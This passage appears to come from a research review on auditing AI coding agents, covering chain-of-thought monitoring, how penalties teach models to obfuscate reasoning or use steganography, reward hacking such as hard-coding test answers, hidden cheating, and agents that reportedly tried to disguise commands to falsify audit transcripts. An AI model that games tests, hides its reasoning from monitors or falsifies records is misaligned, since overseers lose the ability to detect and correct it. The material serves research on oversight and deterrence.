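| STP-Lean | 56.7% → 59.2% | 19.1% → 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with STP | 57.2% → 57.8% | 17.7% → 18.5% |

Step rewards beat rewards for complete proofs alone in most settings. The gains in the table are small, and they include any improvement that extra training on complete proofs would have produced. So even accurate step labels that took almost no effort to obtain did not greatly improve the solver. They are more useful to an overseer for catching every invalid step.

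In the running example, suppose a checker like Lean could detect every shortcut in a bug fix with the same effort as a quick test. With $F=1$, the overseer could then deter the agent by checking just over half of all tasks. This would take 0.5 units of effort per task, compared with 7.35 for the least demanding mix of tests and process audits.

Lean guarantees that a tactic is valid, but a valid tactic can be useless, so Kim and Yun still needed a reward for finishing the proof. Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the person who asked for it meant. And it checks the submitted proof regardless of how the model found it, so a proof copied from a library passes.

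Most work has no such checker because nobody has written rules precise enough for a program to judge each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* partially checks each operation in a program by comparing it with its declared input and output types. This can catch a function that returns text where the program needs a number, but not one that returns the wrong number. Many of an agent's actions are even harder to judge in isolation. A coding agent may open a test file to learn what the software should do or to copy the expected outputs, and the command is the same in both cases.

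## Reading an AI's reasoning, and how it changes in response, from 2025

A coding agent's chain of thought may reveal why it opened a test file, which the command alone does not show. An audit that includes the reasoning can catch shortcuts that an audit of actions alone would miss, and the 90% detection rate in the running example depends on this. Research since 2025 suggests that this rate, which the example has so far treated as fixed, depends on how the developer trained the model, including what the developer did with the findings of earlier audits.

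### What reasoning adds to actions

The OpenAI study *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) used one language model to monitor another for misbehaviour. The monitor caught more misbehaviour when it could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only the agent's actions. One reason is that models often write down what they are about to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives examples such as a model writing "Let's hack" and an agent writing that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to.

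The same paper offers two explanations for why a model's written reasoning can be so revealing. The model may be unable to do the task without writing out its reasoning, or it may just tend to write it out. The first explanation follows from the design of the transformer, used in nearly all leading models, which passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers to produce each piece of text. To carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, the model has to write something and then read it. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the written text. People can usually follow that text because models learned to write from human language.

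A model's tendency to write out its reasoning protects the overseer less than a need to do so, since the model can lose the tendency and still do the task. Memorizing test outputs takes little planning, so a coding agent that mentions doing so is probably doing it out of habit. A shortcut designed to pass both a hidden test and a careful review would take more planning, and is more likely to show up in the written reasoning. Even then, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges, the model could leave the incriminating part out and write only reasoning that looks harmless. A clean chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of honest work when the agent could have cheated without writing anything down.

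In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of monitorability evaluations, which also showed that access to the reasoning often makes monitoring substantially better. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released most of the datasets, with code for a score called g-mean². In statistics, this usually means the share of violations the monitor catches multiplied by the share of honest work it correctly lets through. A monitor that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest work scores $0.9 \times 0.95$, or 0.855. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

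An audit that catches 95% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 10% of honest fixes also scores 0.855, but the two audits suit different uses. Extra false positives do little harm if a flag only makes the agent try again, but they raise the deterrence threshold if a flag brings a penalty.

### When the verdict becomes a penalty

Baker and colleagues also included the monitor's verdict in the training reward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes how this training can teach a model to keep the undesirable behaviour while making it harder to detect in the reasoning. Such obfuscation breaks an assumption behind most of the audit theory, which is that a penalty changes how often people cheat but not how well the inspector can detect it.

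The running example shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose the audit's 90% catch rate is an average. The agent's reasoning mentions nine in ten shortcuts, and the audit catches 96% of these. It catches only 36% of the rest, which it has to spot from the agent's actions. With $F=4$, the agent's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Agent's choice | Chance that an audit catches it | Payoff when the overseer audits 22.2% of tasks | Payoff when the overseer audits every task |
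|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | – | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 96% | −0.07 | −3.8 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning leaves out | 36% | 0.6 | −0.8 |

Auditing 22.2% of tasks is enough to deter the average shortcut, but it makes the silent shortcut the agent's best choice. The overseer would have to audit 55.6% of tasks to deter silent shortcuts too, which would raise the cost per task from 4.4 to 11.1. If the auditor reads only the reasoning, it catches no silent shortcuts, and the agent gains 1 from each however often the overseer audits.

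Training can only reinforce what a model sometimes does, so all this depends on the agent occasionally taking a shortcut without mentioning it. Over thousands of attempts that is not much to ask. Rarer audits weaken the pressure towards silence but do not reverse it. If the verdict brings no penalty, both kinds of shortcut pay 1 and the agent gains nothing by leaving one out of its reasoning. (It does of course gain by taking shortcuts.)

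An overseer who only detects shortcuts in an agent's reasoning can therefore go on reading it, while one who penalizes them teaches the agent to remove the evidence that the next audit needs. For this reason, OpenAI says it is committed to keeping direct training pressure off the chains of thought of its most advanced reasoning models. That rules out the most obvious way to deter a model in training, but an overseer who finds a shortcut can still block the action, ask a person to look, or repair the test that the agent exploited.

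Repairs also carry some risk. If a developer repeatedly reads the reasoning to find loopholes and closes them before the next training run, the loopholes that remain are the ones models exploited without mentioning them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls this a possible evolutionary pressure across training runs. It should be much weaker than the pressure from a direct penalty, though nobody seems to have measured it.

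Other researchers have reproduced the effect of the penalty on small models and found that it generalises. In *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises*, models answered multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a user's opinion or a grader's scores. They were told to ignore the leak but rewarded for answers that used it, and they lost reward when a monitor, itself a language model, caught their reasoning admitting that they had used it. The models ended up following the leak nearly every time, while the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning.

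They then did the same on a kind of task that had not been in their training, and on medical questions where a user held a dangerous false belief. An overseer who penalizes reasoning about one kind of shortcut may therefore stop seeing reasoning about others. It is hard to tell from the study how often this happens. Its graphs show the clearest of four runs, and the hiding carried over less well, and sometimes not at all, when the leak was in ordinary prose instead of marked-off text. The tasks also did not require written reasoning, which makes hiding easier than it would be on hard tasks.

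Some of the altered reasoning contained feigned confusion about the question, followed by an apparent guess at the rewarded answer. Some digressed into remarks about the wording. An attentive auditor might find either suspicious. But some looked like normal working that ended at the leaked answer every time, a pattern an auditor could see only by comparing many transcripts, if at all. According to *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, penalizing the content of reasoning can even produce steganography, in which innocent-looking text carries a hidden meaning.

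### Training that never grades the reasoning

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found in *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* that the chain of thought changes even when a developer tries to avoid the problem by penalizing only the final output. They identified two ways this happens.

The same model normally writes both the reasoning and the output, so a habit of not mentioning something in one can spread to the other. The reasoning also comes first and influences the output, so a chain of thought that never mentions the shortcut is more likely to lead to an output that doesn't mention it either. Training that rewards such an output also reinforces the chain of thought that preceded it.

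One of their tests resembled the coding agent's situation. A model had to submit an answer to a program, and the only reliable way to find the correct answer was to read the script that checked it. The researchers penalized outputs that mentioned this script. The model kept submitting correct answers nearly every time, so it must still have been reading the script, but its reasoning mentioned this less often.

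Drori and colleagues tried a remedy for each route. They used one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, and they changed the training calculation so that the reward for a clean-looking output did not reinforce the reasoning. In the script test, the two remedies together removed the effect and kept the reward high. In another test, where a hint gave away the answer to a question, the remedies kept the reasoning candid, but the model earned almost no reward.

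Their third test is weaker evidence. The researchers penalized outputs containing a particular step in factoring a polynomial, and the step disappeared from the reasoning too. But the behaviour being studied was writing that step, so a model that no longer writes it has stopped the behaviour rather than hidden it. When a reader raised this, the researchers agreed that the test showed a large change in reasoning but not obfuscation.

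*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* found that penalties on a summary shown to the user also led models to hide their reasoning on unfamiliar tasks. Developers routinely train models to produce acceptable-looking outputs, so the effect could already occur in ordinary systems. However, both studies used small models in artificial settings, and neither shows how large the effect is in ordinary systems.

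Rewarding correct answers, without penalizing anything, has had mixed effects on how readable and monitorable a model's reasoning is. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and the Qwen Team's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably easier to read. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that training on checkable answers can by itself make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Rewarding the answer doesn't directly encourage clear or unclear reasoning, so the effect could plausibly vary with the data and the starting model.

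Developers also reward models for keeping their reasoning short, to save compute. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B this way. Another model then rated the completeness and clarity of its reasoning on science questions, using a scale from 0 to 4. The average fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps, and to 3.48 after 200. A shorter transcript takes less effort to audit, which lowers $c_P$, but the loss of completeness and clarity also lowers $d_P$.

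Training a model on documents about monitoring can be enough to change its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment by Haskins and colleagues (2026), who trained the same open model on documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor of its reasoning and a threat of shutdown if the monitor detected any concealment. None of these further documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and the training did not reward or penalize the chain of thought. The model still denied defects but became less open about it in its reasoning. Announcing an audit can therefore affect a model that learns from the announcement, though in this experiment it weakened the evidence in the reasoning without changing the model's conduct.

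### Monitorability during 2026

A model may become harder to audit because it can control what it writes, or because it no longer needs to write much. Models' control over their written reasoning looked weak in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported on 13 models and more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a standard problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or use only lowercase letters. The share of attempts that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

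Telling a model that somebody was monitoring it raised its score slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but longer reasoning made control harder. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score of one open seven-billion-parameter model by more than 90%.

These results are partly reassuring. A model that cannot keep to lowercase letters for several pages would probably struggle to censor itself consistently for that long. But a coding agent with something to hide may need to leave out only one sentence, which is easier. OpenAI described the test as a proxy and an early warning, since it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

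By September, OpenAI had reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than earlier models (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). Its chain of thought contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that OpenAI's chief scientist had helped write the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

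In a November study for OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes. They studied how well models solve problems without a chain of thought, and how well models control the chain of thought when they write one. The ability to solve problems without a chain of thought improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model (the model before any specialized training). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

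Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. In the March result, however, reinforcement learning reduced this control. That result came from a single small model trained on mathematics, so the effect may depend on the model or on what the training rewards. It would be unwise to assume that more reinforcement learning protects the overseer.

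The finding about perplexity is probably more troublesome, because developers can choose not to penalize reasoning, but predicting text well is the whole aim of a base model's training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without visible reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. If this relationship continues to hold, ordinary progress in training will make process audits less effective.

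A change in architecture can have the same effect more abruptly. The argument that a transformer must write out intermediate steps on hard tasks depends on its fixed stack of layers. A design that runs information through the same layers several times can take more steps before it has to write anything. According to draganover, Astra is reportedly such a model.

The AI Security Institute had expected some of this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how the means of overseeing AI were likely to change. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

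The clearest figure concerns mathematics problems that a model had to solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest that any previously tested model had managed would take such a student about six. (These are estimates of difficulty, not of how long the model took.)

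In the institute's tests, recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute's report has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. In the same tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at evading monitors.

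Mathematics differs from planning a deception, so the 40-minute figure may not apply to a coding agent. Still, the rise makes it riskier to assume that an elaborate shortcut must leave a trace in the written reasoning. The overseer then has to rely more on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's finding that one recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, still generally does this, although it can withhold information when told to.

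The running example with $F=1$, where the overseer tests every task and audits some, illustrates the effect a decline would have. As before, the audit catches 96% of shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 36% of those it doesn't.

| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning mentions | Audit's overall detection rate | Tasks to audit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 31.7% | 7.35 |
| 50% | 66% | 43.3% | 9.7 |
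| None | 36% | 79.4% | 16.9 |

Deterrence now takes more than twice as much oversight effort, but it is still possible because the agent's actions reveal some shortcuts. If they revealed fewer than 28.6%, the detection rate would fall below the minimum calculated earlier, and the overseer could not deter silent shortcuts. It is therefore worth testing how well an audit detects shortcuts without the reasoning. The first two rows assume that the agent doesn't choose which shortcuts to mention, so the overseer should budget for the effort in the last row once training has favoured not mentioning them.

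### Training a model to stay readable

If training can make a model's reasoning less informative, it may also be able to make it more informative. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work that rewarded the model whenever a monitor judged its conduct correctly, but the gains were limited and inconsistent. A yes-or-no verdict gives the model little guidance about what to write. The training also depends on one monitor and on the kinds of misconduct that someone thought of in advance.

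Their own method uses no monitor. It rewards reasoning that helps to predict the model's output. For each prompt, the model makes $n$ attempts, each with its own chain of thought and output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model assigns to the output of attempt $i$ after the reasoning from attempt $k$, and let $L_i$ be the length of that output. The reward for attempt $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+p_{i2}+\cdots+p_{in})/n}.$$

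The formula compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after the reasoning from all the attempts. Averaging this comparison over many attempts estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose a model makes four attempts, and one answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.25, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.25)$, or about 1.2, before the division by length. If the reasoning is so vague that the answer is equally likely after any of the four, the reward is zero. A coding agent that describes a general solution and then submits memorized outputs would tend to score poorly, because its description is a poor predictor of the program it submits.

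A model could cheat this reward by inventing a private code in which harmless phrases stand for particular outputs. To discourage this, the method limits how much the model can change the output that follows from a given piece of reasoning, so the words have to keep roughly the same meaning as before. The method also caps the reward for attempts that are already informative, which concentrates training on the least informative ones.

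In one experiment, the researchers started with a model they had trained to pass visible programming tests while hiding this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that hard-coded the test answers. Hidden tests showed which programs really worked.

| Further training | Programs that game the tests | Programs that work | Gaming that the monitor flags | Other programs that it flags |
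|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Reward for informative reasoning, no limit on changed meanings | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for informative reasoning, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Before the extra training, the monitor flagged gamed programs less often than the rest, so a flag was, if anything, slight evidence that a program was not gamed. Informative reasoning restored much of the monitor's ability to detect gaming, and the comparison with longer reasoning shows that little of this gain came from length. Without the limit on changed meanings, the monitor caught more gaming but also wrongly flagged a fifth of the other programs.

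The model's conduct improved as well, even though the reward did not refer to gaming. Most of the improvement came from the model writing different reasoning, which then led to correct code. The training therefore changed the model's behavior as well as revealing it, so an overseer could not learn from the retrained model how often the original cheated.

In the model that had learned to conceal product defects, the method reduced explicit denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases with a defect. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% before. After training for shorter reasoning, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

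It also helped with a model whose reasoning nobody had made harder to read. A monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the final response to a harmful request would be safe. Across three sets of requests, its accuracy rose from 64–68% to 70–75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These gains affect the audit budget. With $F=4$, an audit that catches 1.4% of shortcuts cannot deter the coding agent even if it covers every task. An audit that catches 37.4% can deter it by covering 53.5% of tasks, at a cost of 10.7 per task. This is still well above the 4.4 per task for the audit that catches 90%. The 10.7 figure applies only to process audits without false positives.

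But deterrence brings back the penalty that taught the model to hide its reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) addresses this problem by rewarding informative reasoning while the monitor penalizes misconduct. If that also works in larger models, an overseer could penalize what one audit finds without teaching the model to hide its reasoning from the next. The evidence so far comes from models much weaker than the ones that worry AISI.

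Anwar and colleagues also have not shown that the gains survive further training or a model that actively tries to get around them. Their reward also requires scoring each output after every sampled chain of thought. This takes modest effort for a short program, but increasingly more for an agent that works through a long task in many steps.

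## Audit games played with language models, 2026

Audits during training can deter a language model from taking shortcuts even if the model has no information about them. If audits push the average reward for a shortcut below the reward for honest work, training makes shortcuts rarer. After training, penalties no longer change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so an audit can deter a shortcut only if the model predicts the audit. Otherwise the overseer can only catch shortcuts and correct them.

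### Audits during training

An overseer who is training a model has a reason to prefer frequent, mild audits over the rare, severe ones that Becker's theory favours. Suppose training compares eight attempts at the same bug, four of which take the shortcut. With a penalty of $F=4$ and a detection probability of 0.2, audits catch at least one of the four shortcuts in 59% of such groups. With $F=99$ and a detection probability of 0.01, the shortcut is equally unprofitable on average, but audits catch at least one in only 4% of groups. In the other 96%, every shortcut earns its full reward and training reinforces it, which a few enormous penalties then have to undo.

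*Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested audits on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model was trained to score well with an automatic grader that it could fool, while two better graders served as a proxy for true quality. An audit replaced the first grader's score with the average of the two better graders' scores, and fined the model if the first score had been far too high. The researchers varied the audit rate but kept the expected fine the same. Other models then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than the ones it gave before this training.

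| Audit rate | Fine per unit of excess score | Answers that beat the starting model's |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | None | 68.0% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

At a 5% audit rate, correcting the score improved answer quality by 1.4 points, and adding the penalty improved it by another 2.8. Rare, severe audits barely improved the answers, but they halved the share of the score gain not matched by a gain in true quality. These differences are small, come from three training runs per condition, and measure answer quality rather than how often the model cheated. The audits scored only the finished answer, so they were outcome checks.

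### Why a penalty may not produce honest work

A penalty for detected cheating also favours cheating that escapes detection, as the experiments on obfuscation showed. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) worked out when this happens in a simple model of training. In the model, solving a task earns a reward of 1 and takes effort worth 0.05. Cheating takes effort worth 0.01, and hiding it takes another 0.02. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of hidden cheating, and the developer withholds the reward for whatever the monitor catches.

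| Behaviour | Payoff without the penalty | Payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Open cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Giving up on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 |

Honest work earns less expected reward when the task may be unsolvable. With these numbers, the penalty restores honest work only on tasks that the model is at least 92% likely to be able to solve. On other tasks, training replaces open cheating with hidden cheating, so the monitor raises fewer flags even though the model still cheats.

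The monitor would have to catch over 97% of hidden cheating for a model to do better by giving up on an unsolvable task than by cheating. The developer could instead add a fine of more than 8.7 times the reward. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of honest work, the fine would have to exceed 17.4 times the reward, and at 10% no fine would be large enough.

Under Hochberg's conditions, penalties backfire only if they outweigh the drawbacks of concealment and hidden cheating appears in training, where it can be reinforced. The available data also show some benefit from penalties. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which any penalty came from a detector that reads the model's internal activity. The models earned rewards for passing a visible coding test, and further tests showed whether their programs really worked. The two pass rates differed by more than 30 percentage points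 in 72% of runs without a penalty, and in 53%, 34% and 14% of runs with progressively stronger penalties.

But the detector's scores became unreliable. Of the 119 runs it rated clean, 75 still had a gap of more than 10 points. A developer who penalizes what one check finds therefore needs another check that is kept out of training, such as the hidden tests used here, to learn whether the behaviour improved.

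A developer can also avoid the penalty by repairing the test so that the shortcut earns no reward. In the example, hidden cheating then yields −0.03 and honest work is always better. If the test cannot be repaired, Hochberg suggests also rewarding the model for reporting that a task cannot be solved, and checking some of these reports.

A developer can check too many reports as well as too few. Suppose a model earns 1 for reporting that a task is unsolvable, unless a check shows that it was solvable. If the developer checks 20% of reports, hidden cheating is the model's best choice when the task is between 8% and 35% likely to be unsolvable, and reporting beats it only above 35%. Checking only 14% of reports removes the range where cheating is best, because reporting a doubtful task becomes less risky. If the developer checks still fewer, the model gives up on tasks it could probably have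 solved. The best rate depends on how much cheating the monitor misses, so the developer cannot work it out from the monitor's flags.

Training can also fail to produce honest behaviour even when audits make it optimal. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studied teams of small neural networks, much simpler than language models, that share a reward for every completed task. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, and an auditor fines any agent it catches staying silent. Suppose four agents witness an unsafe task worth 1 to the team, each expects a fine of 0.375 for staying silent, and all four share a policy that sets each agent's chance of staying silent.

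| Chance that each agent stays silent | Team's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | −0.5 |
| 90% | −0.69 |
| 72% | −0.81 |
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 0% | 0 |

The team does best if everyone reports, but a silent team does worse when it starts to report, because the first report gives up the task's reward of 1 and spares only one agent a fine. Training that follows small improvements therefore pushes the team back to silence, unless the rate of silence has already fallen below about 72%.

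In the experiments, teams that had learned to stay silent continued training under audits. None of the 48 runs with one shared network learned to stop nearly all unsafe tasks while still completing legitimate ones. Giving the witnesses of each task separate networks raised the number to 9 of 48 on the same audit budget. When the agents shared both a network and a single random draw, so that they all reported or all stayed silent, all 48 runs succeeded.

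A single coding agent doesn't face this obstacle, because its expected reward rises steadily as it takes fewer unprofitable shortcuts, but teams built from copies of one model might face it. In the example, the same audits would work if they began before silence became a habit.

### Audits after training

When a model's weights are fixed, its response to an audit depends heavily on how clearly the prompt spells out the consequences. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models choose how to report the reasons for an answer. One audit rule gave honest reports the highest expected payoff, and another favoured leaving reasons out. The models nearly always changed their reporting to suit the rule when the prompt listed the expected payoff of each option, but adapted much less when it only described the rule.

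In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two models on 60 checkable tasks and found that mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Su argues that an incentive matters only if it enters the agent's decision. However, the trials measured success, and a model that already does its best can ignore a promised bonus but still respond to a threatened audit.

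Expecting an audit does not necessarily make a model behave better either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test wrongly believed that the scorer would audit their transcripts. According to Hochberg, they looked for ways to falsify the record and managed to disguise some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its own graders and monitors use.

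If audits during training reduced the reward for shortcuts enough to make them not worth taking, the model may keep avoiding them in use, even when it doesn't expect an audit. This is plausible where the work resembles the training tasks, but the overseer cannot deter a new kind of shortcut this way without retraining the model. An overseer who cannot retrain the model should therefore justify an audit by what it can catch, and treat any deterrence as an additional benefit.

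### The solver and the auditor

Agarwal and colleagues trained two models together, a solver that does the work and an auditor that decides whether to challenge it. In the experiments with random audits, by contrast, the researchers set the audit rate. In the basic game, the solver receives $r_A$ for an honest answer or any answer that isn't audited, and $r_M$ for a misaligned answer that the auditor challenges. Whenever it misbehaves, it also gains $\Omega$, which represents the incentive to give a plausible wrong answer. The auditor receives $r_{\text{catch}}$ for a correct challenge, loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ for challenging an honest answer, and loses $r_{\text{audit}}$ for every audit.

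If the auditor challenges a share $p_{\text{audit}}$ of answers, honest work is worth

$$p_{\text{audit}}(r_A-r_M)-\Omega$$

more to the solver than misbehaviour. If a share $p_{\text{align}}$ of answers is honest, an audit is worth

$$(1-p_{\text{align}})\,r_{\text{catch}}-p_{\text{align}}\,r_{\text{fp}}-r_{\text{audit}}$$

to the auditor. Setting both to zero gives the mixed equilibrium:

$$p_{\text{audit}}^*=\frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M},\qquad p_{\text{align}}^*=\frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}}.$$

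Suppose a solver gains 1 by misbehaving and loses 5 if caught. If the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 per audit and loses nothing more for a false positive, it audits 20% of answers and 90% of answers are honest. Doubling the reward for a catch raises the honest share to 95%. With the original reward, a penalty of 2 for each false positive lowers the honest share to 75%, because audits are then worthwhile only if misbehaviour is more common. As in Tsebelis's speeding example, a heavier penalty for the solver reduces the number of audits but does not change the honest share.

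The overseer would prefer honest answers every time and no audits. Fixed rewards cannot sustain this outcome, because the solver gains $\Omega$ by misbehaving when there are no audits. Fixed rewards can place the mixed equilibrium at any pair of auditing and misbehaviour rates, but training generally doesn't settle on it. Auditing and misbehaviour can instead keep rising and falling in turn, as they do between an inspector and a violator.

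Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a controller change the rewards as training proceeds. It picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models with it for a while, and then scores their behaviour on tasks set aside for this purpose. The score reflects what the overseer wants. A correct answer that the auditor accepts scores 1, a wrong answer that it catches scores 0.5, and a refusal to answer scores 0.1. Flagging a correct answer scores −0.3, and missing a wrong one scores −1. The controller uses Thompson sampling, which favours sets of rewards that have recently scored well but keeps trying those whose value is still uncertain.

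The test of the controller used a coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver could write a program or decline, and the auditor could respond with a one-line test meant to make the program fail. The auditor saw the problem and the code but not the solver's reasoning, so it was checking outcomes. The table shows how often the solver submitted a wrong program on held-out tasks.

| Training | Wrong attempts as a share of all samples |
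|---|---|
| At the start | 61.9% |
| Solver and auditor, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed reward profile | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

This is a large difference, but it comes from a single training run of each method. The solver also learned to decline more often, which lowers the rate of wrong attempts without fixing any program. On 400 tasks from a different benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it submitted wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the model trained with a fixed reward for correctness. But it solved fewer of these tasks overall, and it declined so often that it scored worse than the original model on the researchers' own measure of outcomes.

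The experiment provides little evidence about scarce audits. Training used reference tests on every program, so it could distinguish a wrong answer that the auditor missed from a correct one. An overseer with a limited budget couldn't do that. The cycle arises only because the auditor's rewards determine how often it audits. An overseer who audits at random at a fixed rate avoids the cycle without a controller. The controller is more useful when the auditor must judge which answers to challenge.

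### Spot checks of stated reasons

An overseer can reduce the work of a process audit by having the agent state its reasons as separate claims and checking only some of them. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tried this in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* with two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one playing a trader and the other a risk manager. The trader proposed a deal and made up to four claims about it, such as whether it was a hedge and whether its risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited some proposals by comparing randomly chosen claims with the true position. When it audited 30% of proposals, the results were as follows.

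| Claims checked per audit | Audits that failed | Share of approved deals that broke the rules | Borderline deals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 2 | 22% | 1.2% | 98% |
| 4 | 26% | 1.0% | 98% |

Checking one claim therefore did about as well as checking all four. Bańka and Chudziak attribute this to deterrence, since the trader could not know which claim the risk manager would check. Their payoffs make this doubtful. If true and false explanations take the same effort, the share of proposals that must be audited to deter violations in their model is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2, that threshold is one third, but only 30% of proposals were audited. In another test, they raised the gain to 2 and cut the penalty to 1, which raised the threshold to two thirds, yet only 0.4% of approved deals broke the rules.

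A likelier explanation is the rule for approving deals, which relied on the claims even when there was no audit. The share of approved deals that broke the rules stayed below 1% in the main comparison, which included a condition without audits. The audit failure rates are also odd. If 22% of audits of two random claims fail, at least 11% of audits of one random claim should fail, assuming the trader behaves the same way, but none did. Perhaps some errors show up only when the risk manager compares two claims.

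The claims made a much bigger difference than the audits. The risk manager approved at most about 9% of borderline deals without claims and over 96% with them, and all of the borderline deals were within the rules. But the risk manager was set to reject borderline proposals that came without claims, so the gain partly follows from the design. The study also didn't test ordinary written explanations, which might have worked as well. Each interaction happened only once, and every audit had access to the exact truth, which an auditor of a coding agent rarely has.

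It also matters which claims a verifier checks. Zhang and colleagues asked models to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. A verifier can test a rating by changing that part a few times and seeing how often the answer changes. Testing mostly the parts that the model rates as important saves effort, but it rewards the model for giving low ratings to parts that did influence its answer.

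Suppose changing either of two parts of a question changes the answer half the time. The verifier can test one part by changing it three times, and the model loses the squared difference between the rate it claimed and the test result. Even a model that honestly claims 0.5 loses 0.083 on average, because three changes give only a rough estimate. If the verifier chooses which part to test in proportion to the claims, a model that claims 0 for both parts is never tested and loses nothing.

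The verifier can fix this by choosing some tests without regard to the claims. In this example, it would need to reserve just over 25% of its budget for such tests to make honesty better than silence. With ten changes per test instead of three, 9% would be enough. In simulations based on the results for real questions, a perfectly calculating agent hid 37% of the influences when tests followed its claims, but reported 98% of them truthfully when the verifier reserved 10% of the budget. A 10% reserve was enough partly because many parts of a real question either always change the answer or never do.

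An overseer who audits a coding agent mainly when its report mentions opening the test file creates the same incentive. The overseer should also audit a random sample of the reports that don't mention it.

### When the agent knows the schedule

Random audits are ineffective if the audited party knows in advance which rounds will be audited. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a fairness measure in each of 12 rounds. The company was a short program following a fixed strategy, not a language model. One strategy was to report honestly in rounds with a scheduled audit and add five percentage points to the measure in all the others. It escaped detection under all five audit policies in the study, including one that picked four rounds at random but let the company see the choice in advance.

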